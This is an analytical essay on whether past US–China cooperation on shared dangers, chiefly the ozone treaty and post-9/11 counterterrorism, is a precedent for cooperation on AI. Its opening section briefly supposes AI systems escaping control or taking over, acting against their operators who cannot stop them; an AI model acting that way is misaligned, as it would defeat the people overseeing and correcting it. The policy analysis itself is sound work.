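# US–China cooperation on shared transnational threats as a precedent for AI

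## What counts as a shared threat and as lasting cooperation?

The United States and China are strategic rivals, but since the 1980s they have worked together on dangers that threaten both of them, including ozone loss, terrorism, epidemics, financial collapse, loose nuclear material, climate change and synthetic opioids such as fentanyl. Some of that work has lasted decades, some stopped within a few years, and each government has at times withdrawn from it. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the newest of these dangers. People who want the two countries to cooperate on AI often cite the earlier cases as proof that rivals can cooperate, while their opponents cite some of the same cases as proof that these two cannot.

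### The relationship since 2001

The wider relationship swung a good deal while this work went on:

- 2001: In April a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. After the attacks of 11 September, Beijing backed Washington's campaign against terrorism and relations warmed.
- 2008: A financial crisis that began on Wall Street pulled China into the centre of economic diplomacy, and the Group of Twenty displaced the Group of Eight as the main forum for it.
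- 2013–16: Xi Jinping and Barack Obama announced climate targets together in 2014, reached an understanding on commercial hacking in 2015 and formally joined the Paris climate agreement side by side in 2016. This was the high point of joint work on global dangers, although the two governments were quarrelling over the South China Sea throughout.
- 2018: Donald Trump's first administration put tariffs on Chinese goods, Beijing retaliated, and a trade war began.
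- 2020: The COVID-19 pandemic turned into a contest of blame. In July each government closed one of the other's consulates.
- 2022: After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August, Beijing suspended climate talks and cooperation against narcotics and cancelled several military meetings.
- 2023: Joe Biden and Xi met in California in November and restarted military contacts and work on narcotics.
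- 2025: Trump, back in office, raised tariffs on most Chinese goods above 100 per cent in April, and Beijing answered in kind. The two sides backed down in stages and settled on a truce in October.
- 2026: Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

The current détente is recent and fragile. Trump and Xi have extended the tariff truce only to 10 January 2027 and expect to meet for a fourth time, in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect those limits, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington to strain the détente.

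### The claim

Optimists argue that because Beijing and Washington both fear losing control of AI, they can work together on it, as they did on earlier dangers. Loss of control here means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it.

Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, writes in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared perception of threat "may be sufficient to bring even strategic rivals to the ...". His precedents are ozone, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gives a reason why it might. In an interview that Jin and Qian (2025) report in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, he said that countries cooperate when their interests align, that no country wants AI to take over,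 and that any country that found a way to prevent this would gladly tell the others. The columnist Thomas Friedman goes further in *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, writing that the two countries "will have no choice" but to cooperate more deeply than they ever have.

These claims differ in strength. Greminger's implies that the rivals will hold talks, which they have done many times without much result. Hinton's covers sharing safety methods, which a country may lose little by giving away. It does not show that either country would slow its own AI work because the other did. To support Friedman's claim, the record would have to show that common danger reliably overrode rivalry.

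Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), written by two fellows of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, instead presents the record as a series of betrayals in which Beijing withheld information early in the COVID-19 pandemic, made climate pledges while building coal plants at a record pace, and let sanctioned fuel reach North Korea. It lists disease and climate as failures, while Greminger lists them as successes. They can classify the same cases differently because neither defines success.

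### Acknowledging a danger, ranking it and paying to reduce it

The claim that the US and China both fear uncontrolled AI can mean that both governments admit the danger, that both put it ahead of other goals, or that both will give something up to reduce it. The argument from precedent depends on both being willing to give something up, but people who make it usually offer evidence that both admit the danger.

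A danger counts as a shared threat if both governments have publicly said that it harms them, whatever priority each gives it. There is good evidence that AI meets this test. In November 2023 both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first international AI safety summit, which lists loss of control among the possible causes of catastrophic harm. In Shenzhen three years later, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate so that AI always stays under human control, according to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had spoken that month of guarding against shared risks.

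Governments write joint declarations partly for foreign readers, so it helps to know what each government says at home. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) therefore leaves out international declarations and compares 44 government and company documents from the two countries. The team coded the documents line by line in the original languages and graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak. Every major category of risk except privacy showed at least moderate overlap. However, the team collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump revoked the Biden executive order on AI that supplied much of the American material, and did not formally check whether different coders would have graded alike. The concerns the study singles out as common ground, such as the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of systems,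 are also very different from losing control of an AI system.

Governments that acknowledge a shared AI risk in the same words may be worried about different things. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes conferences where everyone identifies shared risks, signs a declaration and goes back to competing. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong 2025), she argues that defining the risk has become part of the competition. Nuclear weapons have a blast yield and climate change has measurable indicators, but "AI risk" can mean mass unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by machines, and each government prefers the definition that suits its own position.

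The two positions are harder to reconcile on how governments rank the shared threat against their other goals. In July 2026 Trump told reporters that America's goal must be to dominate the future and to be "the No 1 superpower in artificial intelligence". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in September he agreed with Xi on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, but said on the same occasion that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. He acknowledged the danger but ranked it below winning. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Dong's university, finds contradictions in both governments' positions, and says Washington wants to discuss shared risks while increasingly treating Chinese frontier AI as a strategic threat. Beijing's ranking is harder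 to establish from its leaders' public statements.

Cases of cooperation also differ in what each country had to give up or accept, such as spending money, losing output, forgoing a military advantage or admitting inspectors. In 2024 Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. People cite this as the first US–China agreement on AI, and it may be a useful one. But MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Each already thought the restraint wise for its own reasons, and neither made it conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander regard this as a model for further talks, in which the two countries would act in parallel and share what they learned. It is weak evidence that shared fear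 can make rivals give something up, since neither country gave up anything it wanted.

Parallel action need not be cheap, though. A government can shut its own polluting factories at great expense without a bargain of any kind.

### Four tests of durability

Lasting cooperation is joint or parallel action that meets four tests: it measurably changes behaviour, survives a change of US administration, survives a crisis in the wider US–China relationship, and continues after the first payment or political favour is used up.

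The first test requires a change in a measurable quantity, such as tonnes of a chemical produced, shipments seized or kilograms of uranium removed. It excludes communiqués, working groups and hotlines that nobody uses. It is also the easiest test to pass by accident, because behaviour may change for reasons unrelated to the other country, so any fall in the quantity still has to be explained.

The second test focuses on Washington because control of the White House passed from one party to the other in 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025, while Xi has led China since 2012. These handovers have damaged cooperation. George W. Bush's administration rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which its predecessor had signed, and Trump's first administration left the Iran nuclear deal and began to withdraw from the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization. Jones (2021), in *Major Power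 Rivalry and the Management of Global Threats*, calls the United States "a serially unreliable actor" on such matters. The third test catches a different kind of reversal, in which one government stops work on a shared threat to punish the other over another issue, as Beijing did over Taiwan in 2022. The fourth distinguishes a state that has come to want the result from one that cooperates only while it gets something in return.

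Cooperation that fails these tests can still be worthwhile, since a six-month emergency may require only six months of cooperation. The tests matter for AI because the danger, if it is real, will last longer than that. Nothing that Trump and Xi agree to in 2026 can pass the second test before January 2029, when the next presidential term begins.

The four tests concern governments. Scientists and think tanks in the two countries have kept up exchanges on AI, and China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay honoured in a contest, argues that this research cooperation intensified while official cooperation broke down. Such work may make later policy easier, but it counts here as lasting cooperation only when a government changes what it does.

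### Four terms, and a leaking roof

Four further terms describe how states get each other to act. An apartment building with a leaking roof illustrates all of them.

An asymmetric threat is a danger that both sides acknowledge but that harms one of them far more. The clearest US–China case is fentanyl, which kills far more people in the United States than in China.

A side payment is money, technology or a political favour that a state receives for joining or complying, as when the top-floor owner offers to cover her neighbour's share of the repair. Issue linkage makes cooperation on one matter depend on the other side's conduct on another, as when the neighbour refuses to vote for the repair until she drops her complaint about his dog. The two overlap, since a state can offer a favour on one matter in return for help on another. They differ mostly in whether the other side experiences the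 arrangement as a reward or as a threat.

Verification means checking that a party does what it promised, without relying on its word.

The argument over AI already involves side payments, linkage and verification. The critics in Force Distance Times fear a side payment, in which Beijing would offer cooperation on AI safety in return for looser limits on American technology, break its promise, and then ask for more. MacCarthy and Schonander want to prevent linkage by keeping export controls on chips out of the safety talks. Verification is so far missing even where the leaders agree. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with their November 2026 understanding.

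The definition of durable cooperation should not include side payments, inspections or the careful separation of issues. Whether these devices make cooperation last has to be learned from the cases, and including them in the definition would assume the answer.

### Which dangers make a fair trial

The claim is that a danger both governments recognise can lead them to work together. A fair test therefore starts with dangers that both recognised and follows what happened, whether it went well or badly. Ozone loss, terrorism, epidemics, financial collapse, loose nuclear material, climate change and synthetic opioids all meet that condition. They also differ in who suffered more, who paid and whether anyone could check compliance, which makes them useful to compare.

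The US and Chinese governments began to cooperate at some point on all seven threats. Because the selection leaves out threats on which they never cooperated, it provides much better evidence about why cooperation lasts or lapses than about how often a shared threat leads to cooperation. Requiring public acknowledgement of a threat also biases the selection, since governments may be readier to acknowledge one when they already see a convenient way to respond.

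The missing cases are hard to list because no cooperation took place, but they exist. Jones, who argues more broadly that exposure to the same danger seldom gives rivals the same interests, notes that Washington and Moscow never treated India's nuclear weapons programme as a common concern, even though they had built the treaty against proliferation together. The nearest equivalent between Washington and Beijing is their own nuclear arsenals. Both governments joined a statement in January 2022 that nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but they had never before agreed to limit their nuclear weapons. A nuclear arsenal endangers everyone and also gives power to the state that owns it. AI has more in common with that than with a hole in the ozone layer, so the seven cases probably make the claim look stronger than it is.

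## Why did China join the ozone treaty, and did it comply?

Ozone is the oldest of the seven cases and the first on Greminger's list of precedents. China refused to sign the ozone treaty in 1987 but joined in 1991, after richer countries had agreed to pay for its switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals. It shut its plants for these chemicals ahead of schedule, but a few years later some Chinese firms were secretly making a banned one again.

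### How CFCs destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers used them as coolants in refrigerators, as propellants in spray cans and as the gas that puffs up plastic foam. They are very stable, which makes them safe to handle but also lets them drift intact into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer. Ultraviolet light there breaks the CFCs apart and frees their chlorine, which then reacts in two steps:

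Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone in a reaction that releases the chlorine again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The American chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism in 1974 and warned that CFCs could persist in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. Most governments did little for another decade, until British scientists found that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released, so a country that kept producing them could undo other countries' cuts.

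### What the 1987 treaty required

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. It originally required its members, called parties, to cut their production and consumption of the main CFCs in steps, to half the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a government can calculate its consumption from factory and customs records.

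The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. It also required parties to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed out, and later products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

The parties can tighten the schedules on the advice of standing expert panels, and a tighter schedule binds them all. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the cuts agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992 bound all parties from the following September. Adding a new family of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

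The United States pushed hard for the treaty. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified documents, White House economists found that doing nothing would cost far more than a ban would cost industry. Reagan backed the treaty against the advice of his more conservative aides.

### Why China stayed out, and what brought it in

The Chinese government acknowledged from the start that ozone loss was dangerous, but it ranked the danger below economic growth. Before China joined the treaty, a spokesman for its environment agency said that if the ozone layer broke down, a fifth of the people harmed would be Chinese. He added that "the call for modernization is so irresistible" that China would go on making the chemicals. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, takes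 his statement as a fair summary of the government's position.

China had twelve CFC factories by 1989. It used only a small share of the world's CFCs, but its demand was rising fast. It refused to join the treaty and argued that the countries that had caused the problem should pay to fix it. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double the 1986 level of CFC production even if all four joined and kept to the rules, because the treaty allowed developing countries a ten-year delay. The rich countries therefore needed China to join and to convert early. At a conference in London in 1989, China's environment commissioner proposed that industrialised countries pay for a global fund in full and supply the costlier substitutes free of charge.

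The biggest remaining obstacle was US opposition to the fund, which George H. W. Bush's administration announced in Geneva in May 1990. The Christian Science Monitor's *CFC Fund Decision Showed Flaws in US Policymaking* called this a last-minute abandonment of earlier commitments. Five weeks later, after criticism at home and lobbying by Margaret Thatcher and others, the administration changed its mind. The sums were modest. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the United States would give $25 million of an expected $100 million (Roanoke Times, 1990). Chinese delegates put their country's costs at about $40 million for the first three years (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

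When the US government agreed to pay into the ozone fund, it said that the fund was not a model for other dangers. In *Statement by Chief of Staff Sununu*, Sununu (1990) described the fund as a response to unique circumstances and called the framework "nonprecedential". He gave conditions for any such fund: adequate evidence of cause and effect, strong evidence that the agreed steps would work, and a reasonable and predictable cost.

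In June 1990 the parties adopted the London Amendment, which set up the Multilateral Fund. They also agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000. Time's *Letting the Earth Breathe Easier* gives the fund's first budget as $240 million over three years. China joined in June 1991. Zhao (2002), in *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*, found that access to the money was a major reason China joined.

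Trade also mattered, though more for some industries than for others. China's refrigerator makers exported a good deal and risked losing customers in the treaty's member countries. Its foam makers sold mostly at home, and Pfluger reports that the fund gave small domestic industries like theirs the motive to switch. The two pressures are hard to separate, but the timing suggests that the money mattered more, since the trade limits were already in the 1987 text and China stayed out until there was a fund.

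### What the fund pays for

The fund opened on 1 January 1991. A committee split equally between developed and developing countries approves the spending, and the World Bank and three UN agencies run the projects.

The treaty's fund pays incremental costs, the extra cost of making the same product without the banned chemical. For example, a refrigerator factory might need $400,000 of new equipment to switch and spend $100,000 more on materials during the period the fund covers, while the new machines save it $50,000. Its incremental cost would be $450,000. If a company from a rich country owns a third of the factory, the fund deducts a third and pays $300,000. The fund does not pay to expand the factory.

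At first the fund paid individual factories, but a grant to one foam maker did nothing to stop its neighbour from expanding. Later it paid China by sector, with money to help a whole industry meet a falling limit on ozone-depleting substances. Zhao (2005), in *Implementing international environmental treaties in developing countries*, found the sector approach much more effective at changing what both government and industry did.

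The largest awards came after those for CFCs and paid for phasing out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the first substitutes for CFCs, which do less damage to ozone. In 2011 the Multilateral Fund granted China $265 million to cut its use of HCFCs by 2015, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *China receives 265 million USD from the Multilateral Fund*. In 2013 the fund offered China more money to end production by 2030. UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) gives the amount as up to $380 million, and UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* gives it as up to $385 million. China had to dismantle the production lines and ensure that plants receiving money did not switch to making HCFCs as an industrial raw material.

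These two awards total around $650 million, about a seventh of the $4.49 billion that the fund approved for all developing countries between 1991 and 2025, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. China's total is higher because it also received money to give up CFCs and other chemicals.

### Compliance, and then CFC-11

China's record was good for its first two decades in the treaty. It met a freeze on CFCs in 1999 and ended their production in 2007, almost three years before the 2010 deadline. The World Bank (2013) counts more than 219,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances phased out through its work with China over 20 years.

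Atmospheric measurements later stopped matching the production figures for CFC-11. This chemical, used mainly in insulating foam, still supplies a quarter of the chlorine that reaches the stratosphere. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, so its concentration should have fallen faster each year as the amount left in old foam ran down. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline had instead slowed, from about 0.85 per cent a year between 2002 and 2012 to only 0.4 per cent a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. They work mostly at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a US government agency that samples air at sites far from any factory.

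The difference in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which put the new emissions in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn CFC-11 levels had begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia, which they had not done before 2013. Montzka and colleagues used a simple model of how air mixes between the hemispheres and the stratosphere to estimate that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about 25 per cent. Unusual winds could account for as much as half of that, but the more detailed simulations could not reproduce the measurements without some rise in emissions. Leaks from old foam could explain the rise only if the share of the stock leaking had doubled within 15 years. Montzka and colleagues thought this improbable and concluded that someone was making CFC-11 without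 reporting it.

A year later, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park et al., 2019) located part of the source. The researchers used frequent readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two stations close enough to China to detect individual plumes of pollution. They traced each plume's path with weather data and computer models, then worked out which emissions on the ground would best explain the readings. Eastern mainland China emitted 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, with the increase mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

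That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The stations cover an area with only about a third of China's population and provide little information about most other countries, so the origin of the rest of the increase is unknown.

Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had looked into China's foam industry and reported in 2018 that use of CFC-11 was "widespread and pervasive", especially in building insulation. The industry exported little and had given up CFCs largely because the fund paid for the change.

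### The Chinese response

Chinese officials denied any gap in regulation, according to Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*. In 2019 the environment ministry said it had "always maintained its tough stance" on illegal production (China Daily, 2019). The government's actions suggest that it saw a larger problem than it admitted.

UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which is China's own account to the other treaty parties, describes raids on three hidden factories in Liaoning and Henan provinces. Inspectors visited 1,172 firms between August and October 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, roughly $200,000. The more promising measure targeted carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, which only 16 Chinese firms produced, as a by-product. From June 2019 the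 ministry kept inspectors at all 16, and it ordered the firms to install meters that reported their output.

Emissions then fell quickly. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) found in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that the world released 18,000 (±6,000) tonnes less CFC-11 in 2019 than in 2018, which brought emissions back to about their 2008–12 level. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent (±30 percentage points) of the drop from the 2014–17 average.

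Montzka and colleagues think enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall. That seems right to me as a first guess, but the evidence only shows that it's probable.

The raids turned up about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11, while excess emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year. Production may also have begun to shrink in 2017, before anyone outside China had published evidence of the problem. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from the same region, both of which can escape when a plant makes CFC-11, started to drop one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did.

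Montzka and colleagues estimate that unreported production averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. Most of that is now in foam that will leak for decades, but they expect the effect on the ozone layer to stay small if the fall in emissions lasts.

An American agency and stations in two neighbouring countries could measure the gas from outside China, so detecting the violation did not require China's permission. China had no national network for monitoring these gases at the time, and planned to start one in 2022. Chinese researchers have since added their own sites. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* uses data from two stations in Zhejiang province that are more sensitive than Gosan to emissions from several eastern provinces.

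### From ozone to climate: the HFC agreements

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer, so industry adopted them in place of CFCs and HCFCs. But they are also powerful greenhouse gases. The United States wanted to use the ozone treaty to cut them, while China had long argued that the UN climate talks should address them instead.

In June 2013, at the Sunnylands estate in California, Obama and Xi agreed to work together and with other countries to phase down HFCs, using "the expertise and institutions of the Montreal Protocol" (quoted in Hart 2013, *China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons*). The treaty's fund had promised China money to phase out HCFCs only two months earlier, so Beijing had recent evidence that the treaty brought financial support.

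Bringing in everyone else took three more years. The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 requires the United States and most other rich countries to cut their production and use of HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036. China had to freeze its production and use in 2024 and must cut them by 80 per cent by 2045.

China accepted the Kigali Amendment on 17 June 2021, and it took effect there that September, according to ChemLinked's *China Officially Accept the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2021). The United States passed a domestic law on HFCs before it ratified the amendment. Trump signed the AIM Act in December 2020, which set the same 85 per cent cut and had strong support from American manufacturers of substitutes. The Senate approved the amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

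The main American complaint was China's status as a developing country. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Forcing the UN's Hand on China* (2024) describes letters to senators in which the free-market group objected that China got an extra decade and could also draw on the fund. Both points are accurate. The fund can even pay to convert a factory a second time if the factory switched to HFCs when it gave up an earlier chemical, according to a UNEP paper for the parties. The Senate agreed with the critics about China's status but ratified anyway, instructing the State Department to seek a change in that status.

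Both countries now limit HFCs through national quotas. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed giving some users of refrigeration equipment more time to switch, but only Congress can remove the overall cap, which is set in the AIM Act. It is unclear whether the second Trump administration has paid the US contribution to the fund for 2025 and 2026. A missed payment would not stop the work immediately, since IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) projected that about $300 million in unspent money would carry over into the 2024–26 budget. The fund was still approving projects in July 2026, when it gave one UN agency $14 million for work in 22 countries, according to Refindustry's *UNIDO secures $14 million for 43 cooling and climate projects* (2026).

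### How much of this was US–China cooperation?

The ozone treaty involved less direct cooperation between the United States and China than the precedent's admirers imply. The two governments dealt with each other directly at Sunnylands, with visible results. American consent to the fund was decisive in 1990, but China was bargaining with all the rich countries at once, and several of them wanted the fund before the United States did. Otherwise, each country carried out obligations it owed to every other party to the treaty.

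The United States paid into a common fund, and the money reached China through the World Bank and UN agencies. This probably helped the cooperation last, because neither government had a bilateral programme it could cancel to punish the other. A country that left the treaty would also have faced its limits on trade with non-members.

The case is poor evidence that fear of a common danger is enough to make countries cooperate. China knew of the danger in 1987 but stayed out of the treaty for four years, until others met its conditions. Those conditions were also unusually easy to meet. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) lists the manageable number of sources and the profitable substitutes that industry developed among the suggested reasons for the treaty's success. Pfluger doubts that this combination will recur.

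### The four tests

The treaty measurably changed China's behaviour. China closed its CFC plants ahead of schedule. When illegal production pushed emissions up, the rise appeared in atmospheric measurements, and emissions later fell back.

The treaty's fund has also survived changes of administration in Washington, including the one that led to US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. *The Kigali Amendment's and China's Critical Roles in Evolving the Montreal Protocol* (2018) records that the parties agreed a $540 million budget for the fund in November 2017, during Trump's first year in office. The main reason for caution about his second term is the doubt over payments in 2025 and 2026.

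Crises in the wider US–China relationship did little harm to cooperation on ozone. China joined the treaty two years after the United States imposed sanctions over the killings around Tiananmen Square. Its crackdown on CFC-11 coincided with the trade war. In August 2022, Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington because of tensions over Taiwan, but it stayed in the Kigali Amendment, which the US Senate approved the next month.

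It is harder to judge whether China would keep cooperating without the fund's money, because the funding has not ended. The fund paid China to give up CFCs, then HCFCs, and its rules allow it to pay again for HFCs. The closest thing to a test involved CFC-11. By 2013 the fund's large new awards to China were for HCFCs, and some foam makers went back to CFC-11, which was banned but cheaper. The government then spent its own money and effort to stop them, which suggests that it wanted the treaty to succeed. But it was also waiting for more instalments from the fund, and it had a reputation to protect with the committee that approved them.

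## What did the two governments trade for agreement on terrorism after 9/11?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, China wanted political support from the United States, rather than the money it had sought for joining the ozone treaty. It wanted Washington to agree that separatists in north-west China belonged to the same enemy as al-Qaeda. The United States partly agreed in August 2002, when it listed one small group as terrorists. China voted with the United States at the UN, shared some intelligence, and let American police and customs officers work in China. The two governments never agreed on who counted as a terrorist, and by 2005 American officials were publicly asking China to do more.

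### What China gave

China's leader, Jiang Zemin, promised George W. Bush by telephone on 12 September that he would cooperate, five months after the Hainan collision. China voted that day for a Security Council resolution against terrorism, and on 28 September for Resolution 1373, which requires every country to cut off funding for terrorists. Much of the record of what followed comes from Kan (2010), *U.S.-China Counterterrorism Cooperation*, a report for the US Congress. She concludes that the cooperation was limited but helped to steady the relationship.

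Terrorism experts from the two countries met in Washington that September and later agreed to meet twice a year. A senior American diplomat, James Kelly, said in December 2002 that the two sides were sharing information "to an unprecedented extent". Very little of that information is public, so its value is hard to judge. Jones adds that the two governments ran joint intelligence operations against Uyghurs based in Afghanistan, which served a Chinese aim at least as much as an American one.

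China also approved an FBI office at the American embassy in Beijing. The FBI had wanted one for years, and its attaché arrived in September 2002. In July 2003 China joined the Container Security Initiative, which posts US customs officers to foreign ports to screen US-bound cargo, but the team in Shanghai did not start work until April 2005.

China sent no troops to Afghanistan. Jiang told Tony Blair, the British prime minister, that military action needed conclusive evidence, specific targets and a role for the Security Council, where China has a veto. Pakistan's president agreed to help the United States five days before a Chinese envoy met him, though some observers credited Beijing with bringing Pakistan, its ally, over to the American side.

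China gave up little by doing most of this, and it had its own reasons to help, including fear of militants trained in Afghanistan and a wish for better relations with Washington. In January 2002 Bush said that "a common danger is erasing old rivalries", which is close to what Friedman now says about AI. Eight days later George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told the Senate that the attacks had not changed the fundamentals of China's approach to the United States.

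### What China wanted

The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people who live in Xinjiang, in north-west China. Many call the region East Turkestan, and some want it to be independent. In January 2002 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its account of the violence there. It blamed "East Turkestan terrorists" for 162 deaths in bombings, arson and poisonings between 1990 and 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Says Radicals Led Attacks and Colluded With Bin Laden*. Dawn's *Beijing defends crackdown* (2002) reported that the cabinet also claimed Osama bin Laden gave one such organisation "unstinting support", and denied using the moment to suppress anyone.

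Washington at first refused to accept this. Francis Taylor, the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, said in Beijing in December 2001 that some people from western China had fought in Afghanistan, but that the United States did not regard "East Turkestan" forces as terrorists. He urged the Chinese government to deal with Uyghur grievances politically.

Eight months later the US government changed its position. On 26 August 2002 Richard Armitage, the Deputy Secretary of State, announced in Beijing that the United States had designated the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM) as a terrorist group, which froze any assets ETIM had in the country. The UN added ETIM to its al-Qaeda sanctions list on 11 September. The Treasury Department's *Press Statement on the UN Designation of The Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement* names Afghanistan, Kyrgyzstan, the United States and China as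 the governments that had asked for the UN listing.

Kelly insisted that the US listing rested on American evidence and was made "not as a concession to the PRC". Critics suspected that Washington wanted Chinese support in the Security Council over Iraq, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Relations with Central Asian States and Problems with Terrorism*. The circumstances favour the critics' view, since Armitage announced the listing in Beijing after months of talks with the Chinese and thanked them for their support at the UN. This does not prove an explicit bargain, and the US government may have believed its evidence and still picked a moment that suited it.

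China got only part of what it wanted. The State Department's table *Terrorist Designation Lists* (2004) shows that the United States never put ETIM on its main list, Foreign Terrorist Organizations. In April 2004 the department put ETIM on a lesser list that bars a group's members from entering the country. By then China had named three other Uyghur organisations as terrorist, and Kan found that the United States had listed none of them by 2010.

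### How good was the evidence against ETIM?

The Treasury Department blamed "elements" of ETIM for more than 200 attacks and 162 deaths between 1990 and 2001. China's cabinet had blamed the same 162 deaths on "East Turkestan terrorists" in general, so the Treasury was attributing a decade of violence to one organisation. The scholar Naarajarvi accepts that most of the incidents happened but thinks many were individual attacks with no link to an organised movement. He points out that the attacks killed fewer than one person each on average, unlike al-Qaeda's mass-casualty bombings.

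No group calling itself ETIM claimed any of the attacks of the 1990s. The earliest mention of the name Kan found dates from 2000, and Chinese officials did not use it in public until after September 2001. Official accounts also conflict on some dates. The UN Security Council's *Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement*, which summarizes the reasons for the listing, attributes to ETIM a May 1998 explosion at a railway warehouse in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, and a March 1999 explosion elsewhere in the region. But Xinjiang's leaders had said that 1998 passed without major violence, and China's 2002 account listed no bombings in the region after 1998.

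Estimates of the number of fighters vary widely. ETIM had about 200 members after recruiting more from 2007, according to the UN summary. In 2002 Xinjiang's Communist Party chief said that about 1,000 Uyghurs had trained in bin Laden's camps and that US troops had captured 300, according to the broadcaster VOA. The United States held 22 Uyghurs at Guantánamo.

ETIM had some contact with al-Qaeda. Its deputy leader said in 2004 that the group had met bin Laden in 1999, and that bin Laden let some Uyghurs train in Afghanistan but did not support their fight against China. Hasan Mahsum, who led ETIM when it was listed, had denied any organisational link to al-Qaeda or funding from it. His successor, Abdul Haq, sat on al-Qaeda's consultative council by 2005, according to the US Treasury. The evidence that ETIM threatened Americans was weaker. The US embassy in Beijing alleged a plot against the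 US embassy in Kyrgyzstan, but the only detail the Kyrgyz foreign minister gave was that one Uyghur had a map of embassies.

An American appeals court examined the secret evidence in 2008, when one of the Guantánamo prisoners challenged his detention. It found that the key documents tying his group to al-Qaeda gave no sources for their claims. The prisoner argued that several of those claims came from the Chinese government. The public evidence supports the claim that a small militant group existed and wanted to fight China, but there is much weaker evidence that the group was responsible for most of the violence in Xinjiang or that it was an arm of al-Qaeda in 2002.

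### The prisoners at Guantánamo

At least 18 of the 22 Uyghurs at Guantánamo, the US military prison in Cuba, had fled from Afghanistan to Pakistan in late 2001. Pakistanis took them in and then handed them to the US military. By late 2003 the Defense Department had reportedly decided it could release 15 of the Uyghurs, including ten it considered low-risk because their enemy was the Chinese government.

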